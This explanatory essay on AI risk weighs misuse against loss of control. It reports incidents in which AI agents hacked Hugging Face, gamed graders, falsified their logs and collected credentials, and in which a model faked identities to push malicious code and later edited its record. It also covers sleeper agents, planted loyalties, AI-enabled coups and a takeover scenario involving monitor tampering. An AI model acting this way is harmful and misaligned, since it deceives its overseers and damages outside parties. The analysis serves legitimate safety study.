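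Dario Amodei, who also discusses this threat in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that the argument's third step infers too much from abstract incentives. In his experience, people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often neat stories about those systems turn out to be wrong, and it is especially hard to predict how a model will generalise from millions of training tasks. He also thinks the argument wrongly assumes, without saying so, that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. He takes Anthropic's research to suggest that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and personalities from the text they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among these.

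Critics of this view reply that the argument doesn't depend on the system having a single goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had already argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a system with a jumble of odd preferences could still satisfy more of them if it had more resources. They also argued that rewarding success on hard tasks produces tenacity, whatever the system prefers. One of their examples is a 2024 hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model. The server that o1 was supposed to attack had failed to start. Instead of reporting this, the model found a way to start it and obtained the answer in the process.

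The reply is convincing about tenacity but weaker on the move from tenacity in one task to a lasting plan against people. The o1 case is no evidence for that move, since the model had what it needed once it had the answer. Still, if nobody can foresee how a model will generalise, nobody can promise that it will generalise safely, and Amodei accepts this. He thinks models will develop many kinds of strange behaviour, that some will be coherent and persistent, and that a fraction of those will be dangerous. He disagrees with the pessimists about how likely the worst outcome is and how far careful training can prevent it.

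### The break-in at Hugging Face

Both sides got a good deal of new evidence in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve hidden data. People had therefore told the agents to hack something, but the instructions made clear that they should use only the specified flaw, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the evaluation organisation METR carried out with Redwood Research. Nobody told the agents to contact one another, get onto the internet or attack another company, and OpenAI had tried to isolate them so that they couldn't.

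Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other. Agents that got stuck looked for other routes and discovered they could leave messages in a shared internal system. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

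The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems mainly to look for information about the automated grader, not for the answers. According to Greenblatt (2026), a Redwood investigator's summary of the findings, they had found a way to cheat on every task within the first four hours. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the grader to check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

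Most of the evidence about disposition comes from the agents' chains of thought, the text a model generates as it works through a problem. METR found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another accepted that the attack was out of scope but decided to continue, noting that its task was impossible and that other agents were taking part. A few agents refused. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that sent an alert.

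Agents also gave each other's messages too much authority. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it shouldn't harm real infrastructure without authorisation. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission.

OpenAI thinks training may have contributed to what happened in July. During a training run that helped produce the main model in the attack, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and probed the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this. OpenAI also believes the secret messaging began as a generalisation from training in which agents were supposed to work together. If OpenAI is right, the disposition came from reward hacking and from cooperation carried over to the wrong setting, and explaining it doesn't require a hidden wish to be free.

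The incident gives some support to the power-seeking argument. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and 66 showed interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting access and other broadly useful capabilities for the group. This is a small-scale version of what the argument's second and third steps predict.

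Other findings fit Amodei's picture better. Agents that believed they had spoiled their own chances volunteered for experiments that could end their runs. One was allowed to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". Such sacrifices may well benefit the group, but they would be surprising if each agent put its own survival first. The agents' scruples were also inconsistent. During a large hacking operation, one agent asked whether it could send a researcher a polite email requesting access to a dataset, and another vetoed this as social engineering.

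METR's findings could be wrong in places. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. They found errors in its work and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

The disposition also depended on the setting. OpenAI had left out protections that it gives customers. In a test after the incident, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. However, OpenAI measured this drop on ExploitGym, where it already knew what to look for.

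### The attack on a software project

The same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident in which an AI system tried to deceive people. The task was again to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of these runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its own model, Claude Mythos 5, did so in nine of its 43 runs. The tenth run involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

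In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, but AISI also hadn't told it to avoid social engineering, thinking this unnecessary for a model with alignment training. AISI had also switched on internet access deliberately and turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the model to conclude that it had to go beyond the intended scope to succeed. The prompt doesn't explain every attack, because in other runs the model had the instructions it needed and still attacked.

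In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation to test whether the model attacked because it believed it was in a simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies.

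So a model can answer a question about harm correctly and then act against its own answer. This makes it harder for developers to learn a model's disposition by asking about it. It also makes a model's reasoning less useful to people who monitor it, because "this is only a test" may be a rationalisation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

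A model's disposition doesn't simply follow from its capability. In a separate analysis of cyber evaluations, AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat some of the time, but that more capable models didn't do so consistently more or less often. It infers that training methods explain much of the difference between models. This is consistent with Amodei's hope that developers can train better dispositions, although AISI studied cheating on tests, which is very different from trying to seize power.

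AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, but Anthropic (2026) describes a milder case in a review of misbehaviour by AI agents. A volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a personal attack on him to coerce him into accepting the code.

### Why neither incident was a loss of control in the full sense

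In both July incidents, people could still stop the agents. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. After a security alert on 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the runs, and it later locked away the main model's parameters. AISI ended all its runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of its own alert, and its agents never tried to break out of their test environment. Both incidents fall well short of Bengio and colleagues' standard for loss of control, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

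OpenAI was slow to use the control it had. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents messaging each other and using forbidden internet access, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. By the time OpenAI stopped the runs, agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI says that if its current system for monitoring chains of thought had been running, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

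Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, pointed out in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, while AISI deliberately gave its agents a way out. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he said.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, is more alarmed. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that, compared with the reward hacks of six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. In her scenario, the next steps would be these:

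- Agents set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company.
- They draw in newer and more capable models, and tamper with the company's security and monitoring.
- The company hands over more and more of its work to these systems, until they control how it develops AI.
- Governments and armed forces come to depend on the same systems, which could then seize power by force.

Writing in late August, she expected leading agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months. "More than halfway" is an impression that can't be checked against any scale. Passive loss of control would also prepare the way for active loss of control, because the later steps need a lot of help from people, who would have to keep supplying computing power and delegating work for as long as the operation stayed hidden.

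The scenario also requires agents that work hard to deceive people. The Hugging Face agents put great effort into falsifying the records of their own actions, and succeeded in small tests in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, but they were mostly trying to fool an automated grader. METR found only rare and weak signs that they tried to hide from humans. Cotra thinks they could easily have done more to deceive human investigators if they had focused on it. Mythos 5 did try to fool humans, on a much smaller scale, by inventing people and editing a record. Nobody has yet reported an incident that combined Mythos 5's deceit with the numbers and organisation of the Hugging Face agents, and Cotra doubts that such a group would give as clear a warning as the Hugging Face agents did.

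## Does the line between misuse and loss of control hold?

Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face, but people there chose to test the agents on hacking, left out protections that customers get, and missed earlier warnings. The incident counts as loss of control if judged by intent, yet human decisions explain much of it. Well before it happened, some researchers were arguing that people should stop dividing AI risk into misuse and loss of control.

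Those who maintain the distinction can point to five practical differences between misuse and loss of control: who intends the harm, whom a defender has to watch, how many independent sources of danger there are, whether copies of a model fail together, and what would happen if an AI system did exactly what its user wanted.

### Five differences

Misuse involves a human who wants the harm, whereas no human wants it when loss of control is unintended. This affects deterrence, because societies have long experience of dealing with people who want to hurt others. Shah and colleagues point out that the police can stop an attack before it happens, and that the threat of prison deters most people. They worry that AI will weaken these defences by helping attackers avoid detection and do without accomplices. Even so, nothing comparable exists for a model. A developer can threaten to retrain a model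 or switch it off, but if the power-seeking argument is right, that threat gives the model a reason to resist.

Developers watch users to prevent misuse, but to prevent loss of control they have to watch the model, starting before it has any users, because agents can do damage during internal tests.

Misuse and misalignment also need different tests. To check their safeguards against misuse, Shah and colleagues have a team try to misuse the model. They give the team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker might put in more effort. If the team still fails, outsiders will probably fail too. This reasoning doesn't carry over to a misaligned model, which may behave well only because it recognises the test. Shah and colleagues also warn developers that if they use a monitor's verdicts to train the model it watches, the model could learn to hide its bad behaviour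 instead of giving it up. Hackers learn from their failures too, but not through training by the developer.

Misuse can come from a very large number of people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it "plausible if not overwhelmingly likely" that some of an AI system's users will have bad purposes, and these people mostly make up their minds independently of one another. By contrast, only a handful of companies train the most capable models. So a defender against misuse should expect a steady supply of attempts and try to stop nearly all of them. A defender against misalignment has far fewer systems to check, but a mistake about any one of them could be very costly. (Open-weight models blur this difference, because anyone who retrains one may create a new misaligned system.)

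Copies of a model have the same parameters, so they also have the same flaws. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of one model, and each has a 1% chance of sabotaging its work. If the copies fail independently, about ten will commit sabotage and the other 990 can report them. The chance that all 1,000 take part is 0.01 to the power of 1,000, which is effectively zero. But suppose instead that the 1% is the chance that training has given the model a disposition to sabotage, which every copy then shares. The expected number of saboteurs is still ten, but now there is a 99% chance that no copy commits sabotage and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do, with no other copies to report them.

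The Hugging Face agents fell between these extremes. More than half joined the attack and a few refused, so even similar agents can act differently when their tasks and messages differ. But METR found none that alerted a human. Because the agents also talked to one another, it is hard to say how much of their agreement came from shared parameters and how much from persuasion.

Misuse has its own version of this problem. A prompt that gets one copy of a model past its safeguards will often work on other copies, and people can share such prompts. But each attacker still needs a motive, which a shared prompt doesn't provide.

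### What perfect alignment would do

An AI system that always did exactly what its user wanted would never turn on that user, so unintended, active loss of control would disappear. But the militant group from the blackout example could still black out half a continent, and more easily than with a less obedient system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explain that people who can't get a system to reliably pursue their goals can't use it for a complicated plan, such as setting up a dictatorship.

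Some safety research involves a similar tension. Researchers often want AI systems to be *corrigible*, meaning that people can correct them after training. This protects against a system with the wrong goals, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that whoever can correct a system can also give it a new purpose, including a terrible one.

Alignment doesn't have to make misuse worse, though, because a lot depends on whose goals the system shares. A system aligned with a responsible developer would refuse the militants' request, but this wouldn't help if the developer were the bad actor. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider the extreme case of a system aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally. In principle, there would be nobody outside the group for it to harm. In practice, they say, other people can use the same training techniques to replace the system's goals with their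 own, and current safety training takes few resources to overwrite.

Alignment can also be partial. One system might be aligned enough not to seize power and still be hard to use for a catastrophe. Another might follow instructions well enough to carry out one disastrous attack but be untrustworthy in the long run. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe this second case as the worst of both worlds.

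This last difference is the best reason to treat the two threats separately. A complete solution to one can leave the other unchanged or even make it worse, which couldn't happen if they were the same problem.

### People who see the danger and go ahead

All five differences assume that somebody or something is pursuing the harm. The machine learning researcher David Krueger objected in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) that this leaves out the most likely scenario, in which people can see the danger and carry on regardless. He was criticizing the older terms, "accident" and "misuse". He argued that calling a disaster an accident excuses the people who built and deployed the system, as though they couldn't have known, while calling it misuse suggests that someone intended exactly that outcome.

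Krueger thinks almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. He expects reckless deployment to be normal for any technology that can seriously harm outsiders, unless regulation prevents it. He therefore thinks most of the existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change.

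Much of the discussion under the post was about the word "accident". One commenter pointed out that people speak of the Three Mile Island accident even though the presidential commission on it assigned plenty of blame. Another replied that road safety specialists are abandoning the word because it makes a crash sound like nobody's fault. A third commenter thought that Krueger's own term, "structural", might excuse more than "accident" does. People blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, but "structural" can suggest that no particular person or organisation did anything wrong.

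The terms have changed since then, and "misalignment" doesn't imply that nobody was at fault. But Krueger's complaint still applies, because the word draws attention to the model and away from the people who trained it and the competition they were in.

In the most useful reply in the thread, the writer drops the word but keeps the distinction, seeing a "pretty solid dichotomy" between an AI system that does what its designers specifically intended and one that does things they never wanted. Even gross negligence by the designers doesn't move a case from one category to the other. Another comment gives a practical reason for the distinction. Many newcomers assume that a warning about AI killing everyone must be about someone ordering it to, because that sounds realistic, while a system acting on its own sounds like science fiction. A writer who can't separate the two cases will have trouble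 correcting this assumption.

Krueger answered that intentions are less clear than this suggests. In an example from the thread, two countries are at war and each orders its AI system to win. Together, the systems kill everybody. Each does roughly what its generals asked, but the generals did not want extinction. "Intentions are perhaps best thought of as incomplete specifications," Krueger wrote. The commenter who offered the example considered it an edge case and said that a power-seeking system killing everyone is clearly unintended.

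Krueger is right that the two categories don't cover everything, and the war is a good example of what they miss. He is less convincing when he says the distinction is hardly ever useful. Of two equally careless companies, one might release an obedient model without safeguards, which a customer then uses for an attack, while the other might end up with a model that ignores its operators. Both companies deserve blame, and competition may have pushed both of them into it, but their engineers have different technical problems to fix.

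Another way to deal with negligence is to broaden the definition of misuse to include it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* counts reckless deployment without adequate safeguards as misuse, along with intentional harm. But the broader definition makes "misuse" less informative, because a developer can no longer tell from the word whether to worry about the users or the model.

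### California's case against OpenAI

A dispute of this kind is now before a court in San Francisco. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Bonta says OpenAI is a "public nuisance" under state law, and he wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits it made from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

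In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI systems as science fiction. He says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He blames a company culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. His explanation is very close to Krueger's account of how disasters happen. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, but he doesn't allege that anybody there wanted the attack.

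He also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These can't all have been losses of control in Bengio and colleagues' strict sense. But if the figure is right, agents slip out of OpenAI's control fairly often, and the company will find it hard to claim that it didn't foresee the next case.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He also said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

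His first point is partly a structural defence. If every laboratory has the problem, a court order against one of them won't remove it, a pattern Zwetsloot and Dafoe would recognise. But if the whole industry has identified the problem, OpenAI could foresee it too. A change at OpenAI alone might also have been enough to prevent this attack, since the company says its current monitoring would have flagged it in advance.

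The suit treats foresight and intent as separate. Bonta has to show that the agents did something their developer didn't want and that the developer should have expected it. He doesn't have to show that a hostile user was involved. If he wins, OpenAI will have a stronger incentive to deal with models that exceed their instructions, but a better system for banning customers wouldn't help with that problem.

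### When the AI system does the rest

Richard Ngo would drop the distinction. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk he offers as a provocation, he starts by noting that AI systems are changing from tools into agents. Someone misusing a tool has to take part at every step, but may only have to give an agent one instruction.

The blackout example fits his argument well. In both versions, software breaks into the control room and the power goes out, so an engineer at the power company sees much the same thing. The engineer cannot tell whether a human is behind it and, for the first few hours, has little reason to care.

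Ngo also argues that technical work against one threat often helps against the other. Monitoring what a model does takes much of the same equipment as monitoring what users ask of it. A model that is waiting for a chance to turn on its developers resembles one with a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that somebody has planted, because certain inputs make either model behave completely differently. When one AI system sends another a message that makes it misbehave, the problem is similar to a *jailbreak*, a prompt that a person writes to get a model past its safeguards.

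These comparisons work well for detection. They say less about how anyone should respond once the alarm has gone off.

Ngo's point about the size of the actor is stronger. People usually discuss biological weapons as a danger from terrorists with open-weight models. He thinks that militaries have probably built most of the worst ones, or would build them, and that this may reverse the usual conclusion that open weights should be restricted. A state will have capable AI whether or not anyone publishes the parameters, so publication might mainly help the defenders. Scale matters for misalignment too. A misaligned system is a very different threat on one server in the Bahamas, in a product with a million users, or throughout a major military. If all we know about a danger is that it is "misuse", we don't know whether to support or oppose open-weight models.

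### The misaligned coalition

Ngo proposes replacing the two categories with the *misaligned coalition*, a group of humans and AI systems that tries to take power illegitimately. Terrorist groups and lawbreaking corporations can be examples. He thinks defenders can mostly treat the problem the same way whether the humans are in charge, the AI systems are, or nobody knows which.

Ngo sorts coalitions by size instead. People who worry about small coalitions tend to fear that AI will spread too widely, while those who worry about large ones tend to fear that too few people will control it. He suspects that these fears could divide people in the United States along party lines, and he hopes a shared concept will keep researchers from splitting the same way.

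The concept is most helpful during an attack. Hugging Face, for example, had to cut off its attackers' access regardless of who had sent them. The concept also covers cases that are not purely misuse or misalignment, such as a misaligned model recruiting a criminal to smuggle out its parameters.

A single category for taking power illegitimately covers less than the two categories it replaces. A loner who wants to kill as many people as possible isn't trying to take power, and neither is a company that slowly loses the ability to run its grid by hand. The word "illegitimately" is also hard to apply in the cases that matter most. A head of state who puts AI systems in control of the army may have changed the law first, and people will disagree about whether this was a seizure of power until it is too late to do much about it.

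Who was in charge also matters once the attack is over. Suppose the police arrest all the militants and seize their computers. If the militants were giving the orders, the plot is probably finished, and a hospital that uses the same model to schedule operations has no new reason to distrust its copy.

If the model was giving the orders and the militants were its helpers, the arrests have only removed some of the helpers, and other copies of the model may be carrying on elsewhere. The hospital now has a serious problem, because its copy has the same parameters and could have the same disposition. After misuse, the developer needs to make the model refuse more requests or do more to keep such people from using it. After a takeover attempt by the model, the developer instead needs to find out why the model did something nobody had asked for, and every copy may have to come out of service until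 it does.

So defenders can often set up alarms without knowing who is in charge, as Ngo says, but they need to find out before deciding that the danger is over.

### Orders to escape, and tyrants who lose control

A person can order an AI system to escape from everyone's control. This is both misuse and deliberate loss of control, because the two labels apply to different moments. Before the system escapes, a refusal or an account ban could prevent it. Afterwards, the person who gave the order has no more control over the system than anyone else.

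Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish two kinds of alignment, which helps explain how an obedient system can end up outside its user's control. A system is *statically* aligned with someone if it shares their current goals, and *dynamically* aligned if it keeps up when those goals change. A system that has accepted an order to ignore all later orders may be statically aligned with its user when the order is given, but it won't obey if the user later has second thoughts. Arresting the user before the order might have prevented the disaster, but an arrest afterward would only punish them.

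A would-be tyrant might use an AI system to seize a country, wrongly believing that the system is loyal, only for it to help with the coup and then keep the power for itself. One commenter on Krueger's post would classify this as an accident, because what you wanted to do with an AI system doesn't matter if you're completely unable to achieve it.

That is right about the outcome, but it understates the tyrant's contribution. Most people in the country would oppose the plot, so the tyrant can't ask many of them to check on the system, which will have to get access to weapons and secrets with almost nobody watching. The tyrant is also likely to be in a hurry, and may train the system for deception and attack, which could make its disposition worse. Stopping the tyrant would have prevented this loss of control, even in a country that knew nothing about alignment.

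After an AI-assisted coup, it may be unclear for some time whether the human leader or the AI system is in control. A misaligned system might use the leader as a figurehead, obeying most orders until it no longer needs a figurehead. During that period, everyone, including the leader, would believe that the coup had succeeded and a human was in charge.

### Coups with obedient AI

Forethought, a research organisation, has studied would-be tyrants whose AI systems do obey them. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) sets out two parallel threat models that differ only in who gains power. In both, humanity develops superhuman AI, which then seizes power. In an AI takeover, the AI is misaligned and power-seeking and seizes power for itself, while in an AI-enabled coup, a small group controls the AI and it seizes power for them.

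The people they worry about most are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Even a dictator today depends on soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out orders and a workforce to keep the economy going. These people can refuse, which limits what any ruler can do. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove the limit in three ways:

- Leaders could openly replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them alone.
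- Someone could build AI systems with a secret loyalty.
- A few people could get exclusive access to the most powerful systems, and use them for weapons design, hacking and political strategy.

A small force may be enough. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening.

Such a coup resembles misuse on two of the five differences, because a human intends the harm and perfect alignment with the leader would make things worse. It resembles loss of control on the other three, because the danger comes from inside the organisation, there are few possible sources of it, and thousands of copies of the AI would act together. Safeguards against bad customers would be nearly useless, since the leaders decide what the safeguards are.

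The overlap with loss of control extends to the defences. Davidson and colleagues recommend audits of what models are loyal to, monitoring of what AI systems do, openness about their capabilities, and security that stops insiders from tampering with training. All of these would also help against a misaligned model. But while a company's leaders normally want to know whether their model is plotting against them, they have a strong reason to switch off the monitoring if they are the ones plotting. Somebody outside the company therefore needs the power to keep it on.

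### A model that secretly serves one faction

A secret loyalty is the hardest case to classify, because the answer depends on whose wishes we compare the model's behaviour with. Suppose a few engineers at a developer secretly train a model to favour a political faction, and the government then buys the model to run its communications. The model is misaligned with the government, its official operator, but does what the faction wants. Shah and colleagues define misuse and misalignment by reference to the developer's intent, which doesn't settle the case when the developer's staff disagree about what the model is for.

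Davidson and colleagues illustrate the danger with a fictional head of a US government AI project. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has them build a hidden loyalty to him into every new generation. Outside testers miss it because his project is too far ahead of them. The military then installs the systems in its drones and tanks, and when the president threatens a foreign war, combat robots surround the White House.

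The story assumes capabilities that nobody has demonstrated together, but experiments give some support to the idea that a model could hide its goal. Researchers have built small-scale "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they get a chance to act on it.

A model with a planted loyalty and a model that has developed a hidden goal on its own could look identical in every test. Ngo makes this comparison between backdoors and deceptive models, and it is fair here. An auditor should search for planted loyalties and hidden goals in the same way.

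Once the auditor has found something, the two cases differ again. If somebody planted the loyalty, there may be altered training data, access records and people to question. Whoever did it could do it again, so retraining the model is pointless unless the developer also removes them. If the goal came from ordinary training, there is no culprit, and the developer has to assume that its next model will turn out the same way unless it changes how it trains.

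Intent and control are therefore separate questions, and people make mistakes when they assume that answering one answers the other. The table below applies both questions to the cases in this section and a few earlier ones.

| Case | Does a human intend the harm? | Does a human control the AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Militants order a blackout | Yes | Yes, the militants |
| A grid system locks out its engineers | No | No |
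| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | No, though California alleges that OpenAI could have foreseen it | Not during the attack, but people later stopped the agents |
| A company can no longer run its grid without AI | No | In theory, but nobody dares to switch it off |
| Two countries' AI systems kill everyone in a war | Each side means to harm the other, but neither wants extinction | Each side directs its own system, but nobody controls the result |
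| A person orders an AI system to escape all control | Yes | Only until it escapes |
| A would-be tyrant relies on a misaligned AI system | Yes, though the tyrant wanted a different outcome | No, though the tyrant may believe otherwise |
| Leaders seize power with obedient AI | Yes | Yes, the leaders |
| A model secretly serves one faction | Yes, the faction | Yes, the faction, while the official operators only seem to |

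## Why does the risk of misuse depend on how hard a weapon is to make?

The earlier calculation about 300 million people with a capable AI model used a 1% chance of success for each serious attack. For a real weapon, the chance could be far lower or higher, depending on how hard the weapon is to make and how much of that difficulty AI can remove.

Risk analysts commonly estimate the danger by multiplying three numbers:

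> expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Suppose people make 20 attempts a year with some weapon, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and each success kills 5,000 people. The expected harm is 100 deaths a year, although most years would have no deaths and about one in 50 would have 5,000. The average is still useful for comparing weapons or deciding how much to spend on prevention.

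A rise in one of the three numbers increases the risk only if the others don't fall enough to offset it. For example, a chatbot that encouraged thousands of amateurs with little chance of success would increase the number of attempts but lower the average success rate.

To succeed, an attacker has to complete every step of the risk chain. If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one makes success at another neither more nor less likely, the chance of completing the chain is the product of the chances at each step:

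> chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If making a weapon takes four steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all four is about 6%. The overall chance can never be higher than the chance of completing the hardest step. If help makes a step certain to succeed, the overall chance is multiplied by 1/p, where p is that step's original chance of success. Help with a step that stops 999 people out of 1,000 can therefore make success 1,000 times as likely, while help with a step that nine out of ten would complete anyway makes little difference.

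### What "hard" can mean

A weapon may be hard to make because it requires a rare or closely guarded material, or know-how that is difficult to learn from written instructions. It may also be expensive, slow to make, or hard to work on in secret.

AI supplies knowledge and planning far more readily than materials. A model that can explain something to one person can explain it to a million at almost no extra cost, but it can't increase the supply of a rare metal. Tacit knowledge falls between the two. AI also saves more money on staff than on equipment. For example, the group in Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers still needed a rocket to test.

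The longer a project takes, the harder it is to keep secret. Suppose the police have a 2% chance of catching a group in any given week. A 50-week project then has a 36% chance of staying secret to the end. If AI halves the time, that chance rises to 60%, even though the AI hasn't helped the group hide.

### Two invented weapons

The table below compares two imaginary weapons. Weapon A needs a material that almost nobody can get. Weapon B uses ordinary materials, but almost nobody has the skill to build it.

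| Step | Weapon A | Weapon B |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Materials | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Construction | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Delivery | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Chance of success without AI** | 0.00002 | 0.00005 |
| **Chance if AI makes information and construction certain** | 0.0005 | 0.25 |

Without AI, one in 50,000 attempts with weapon A succeeds, and one in 20,000 with weapon B. A historian looking back over a century of failed plots would probably see no difference between the two weapons.

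With AI, the chance for weapon A rises 25-fold, to one in 2,000, and the chance for weapon B rises 5,000-fold, to one in four. AI gives the same help in both cases, but it removes the limiting step only for weapon B. Even an AI system that also made delivery certain couldn't raise weapon A's chance above one in 1,000, because that is the chance of getting the scarce material.

Assuming that AI makes construction certain is extreme. If AI made obtaining the information certain but raised the chance of completing B's construction step only from 0.001 to 0.01, the overall chance of success would be 0.0025. That is still a 50-fold increase, and five times the chance for weapon A with perfect help.

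A defender can halve the overall risk by halving the chance that an attacker succeeds at any one step. With weapon A, a government can concentrate on guarding the material, and leaked information will do limited damage as long as the material stays secure. With weapon B, there is no such store to guard, so prevention depends more on safeguards on the AI model.

### Putting estimates into the formula

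AI companies test how much their models know about biology, but the scores don't measure how many people might die. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tried to convert test scores into estimates of deaths from attacks by lone attackers and very small groups that set out to start an epidemic. He began with the number of people at three levels of education. He then estimated what share could make a virus, how many of them the authorities would stop, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people would die.

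In his main scenario, AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a dangerous virus and also helps them plan the attack. If nobody takes further precautions, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to about 14,000 a year.

Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%, which is a much wider spread than the sevenfold effect he attributes to AI. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) reviewed the work and gave similar median estimates of 0.1% without AI help and 0.6% with it. That is mildly reassuring, but they were reviewing his model, so their agreement can't show that it has the right structure.

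Righetti assumed that AI would double the rate at which people without a biology doctorate try to make a virus, though that rate would still be well below the rate for biologists who have one. If he is right, making a weapon easier to build raises the expected harm in two ways, because more people decide to try and each attempt is more likely to succeed. If the chance of success rose tenfold and the number of attempts doubled, the expected harm would be 20 times as high.

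### A few strong attackers or many weak ones

How hard a weapon is to make also affects who is likely to use it. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) asked whether the main biological risk comes from the many people with few resources or from the few powerful actors. In their model, an attacker has to pass a series of independent steps. The chance of passing each step rises with the attacker's power along an S-shaped curve, which stays near zero for weak attackers, climbs steeply and then levels off for strong ones. Power follows a *power law*, meaning that a great many actors are weak and a few are extremely strong.

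Sandberg and Nelson found that if an attack happened, the attacker would probably be powerful, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps an attack requires falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 weak attackers each have a 10% chance of succeeding at each step, ten strong attackers each have a 90% chance, and each attacker tries once.

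| Steps | Expected successes by weak attackers | Expected successes by strong attackers | Share by weak attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 2% |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 | 13% |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 | 58% |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 | 93% |

If a weak attacker has a one in ten chance of completing each step in making a weapon, removing one step makes them ten times as likely to succeed. It barely helps a strong attacker, who would probably have completed that step anyway. An AI system that reliably guides a beginner through a step has much the same effect as removing it. If AI reduces the steps from five to two, a government that concentrates on hostile states and large organisations could go from watching the right people to watching almost entirely the wrong ones.

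The steps in making a weapon usually differ in difficulty. Sandberg and Nelson found that when they do, the hardest step limits an attacker most. AI could therefore remove several easy steps without much effect on who succeeds. Sandberg and Nelson concluded that defenders should make sure the steps are hard enough and that attackers can't easily bypass them.

In a reply, Montague (2023) says Sandberg and Nelson believe that disgruntled graduate students and amateur biologists together pose most of the danger. That matches their result for a short chain of steps, but they found the opposite for a long one. Montague would emphasise intelligence work to detect the large research programme that a highly destructive biological weapon would require. This makes sense if one step is so hard that only a large programme can get past it, because such a programme is difficult to hide, but it would do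 little against a weapon that one person could make alone.

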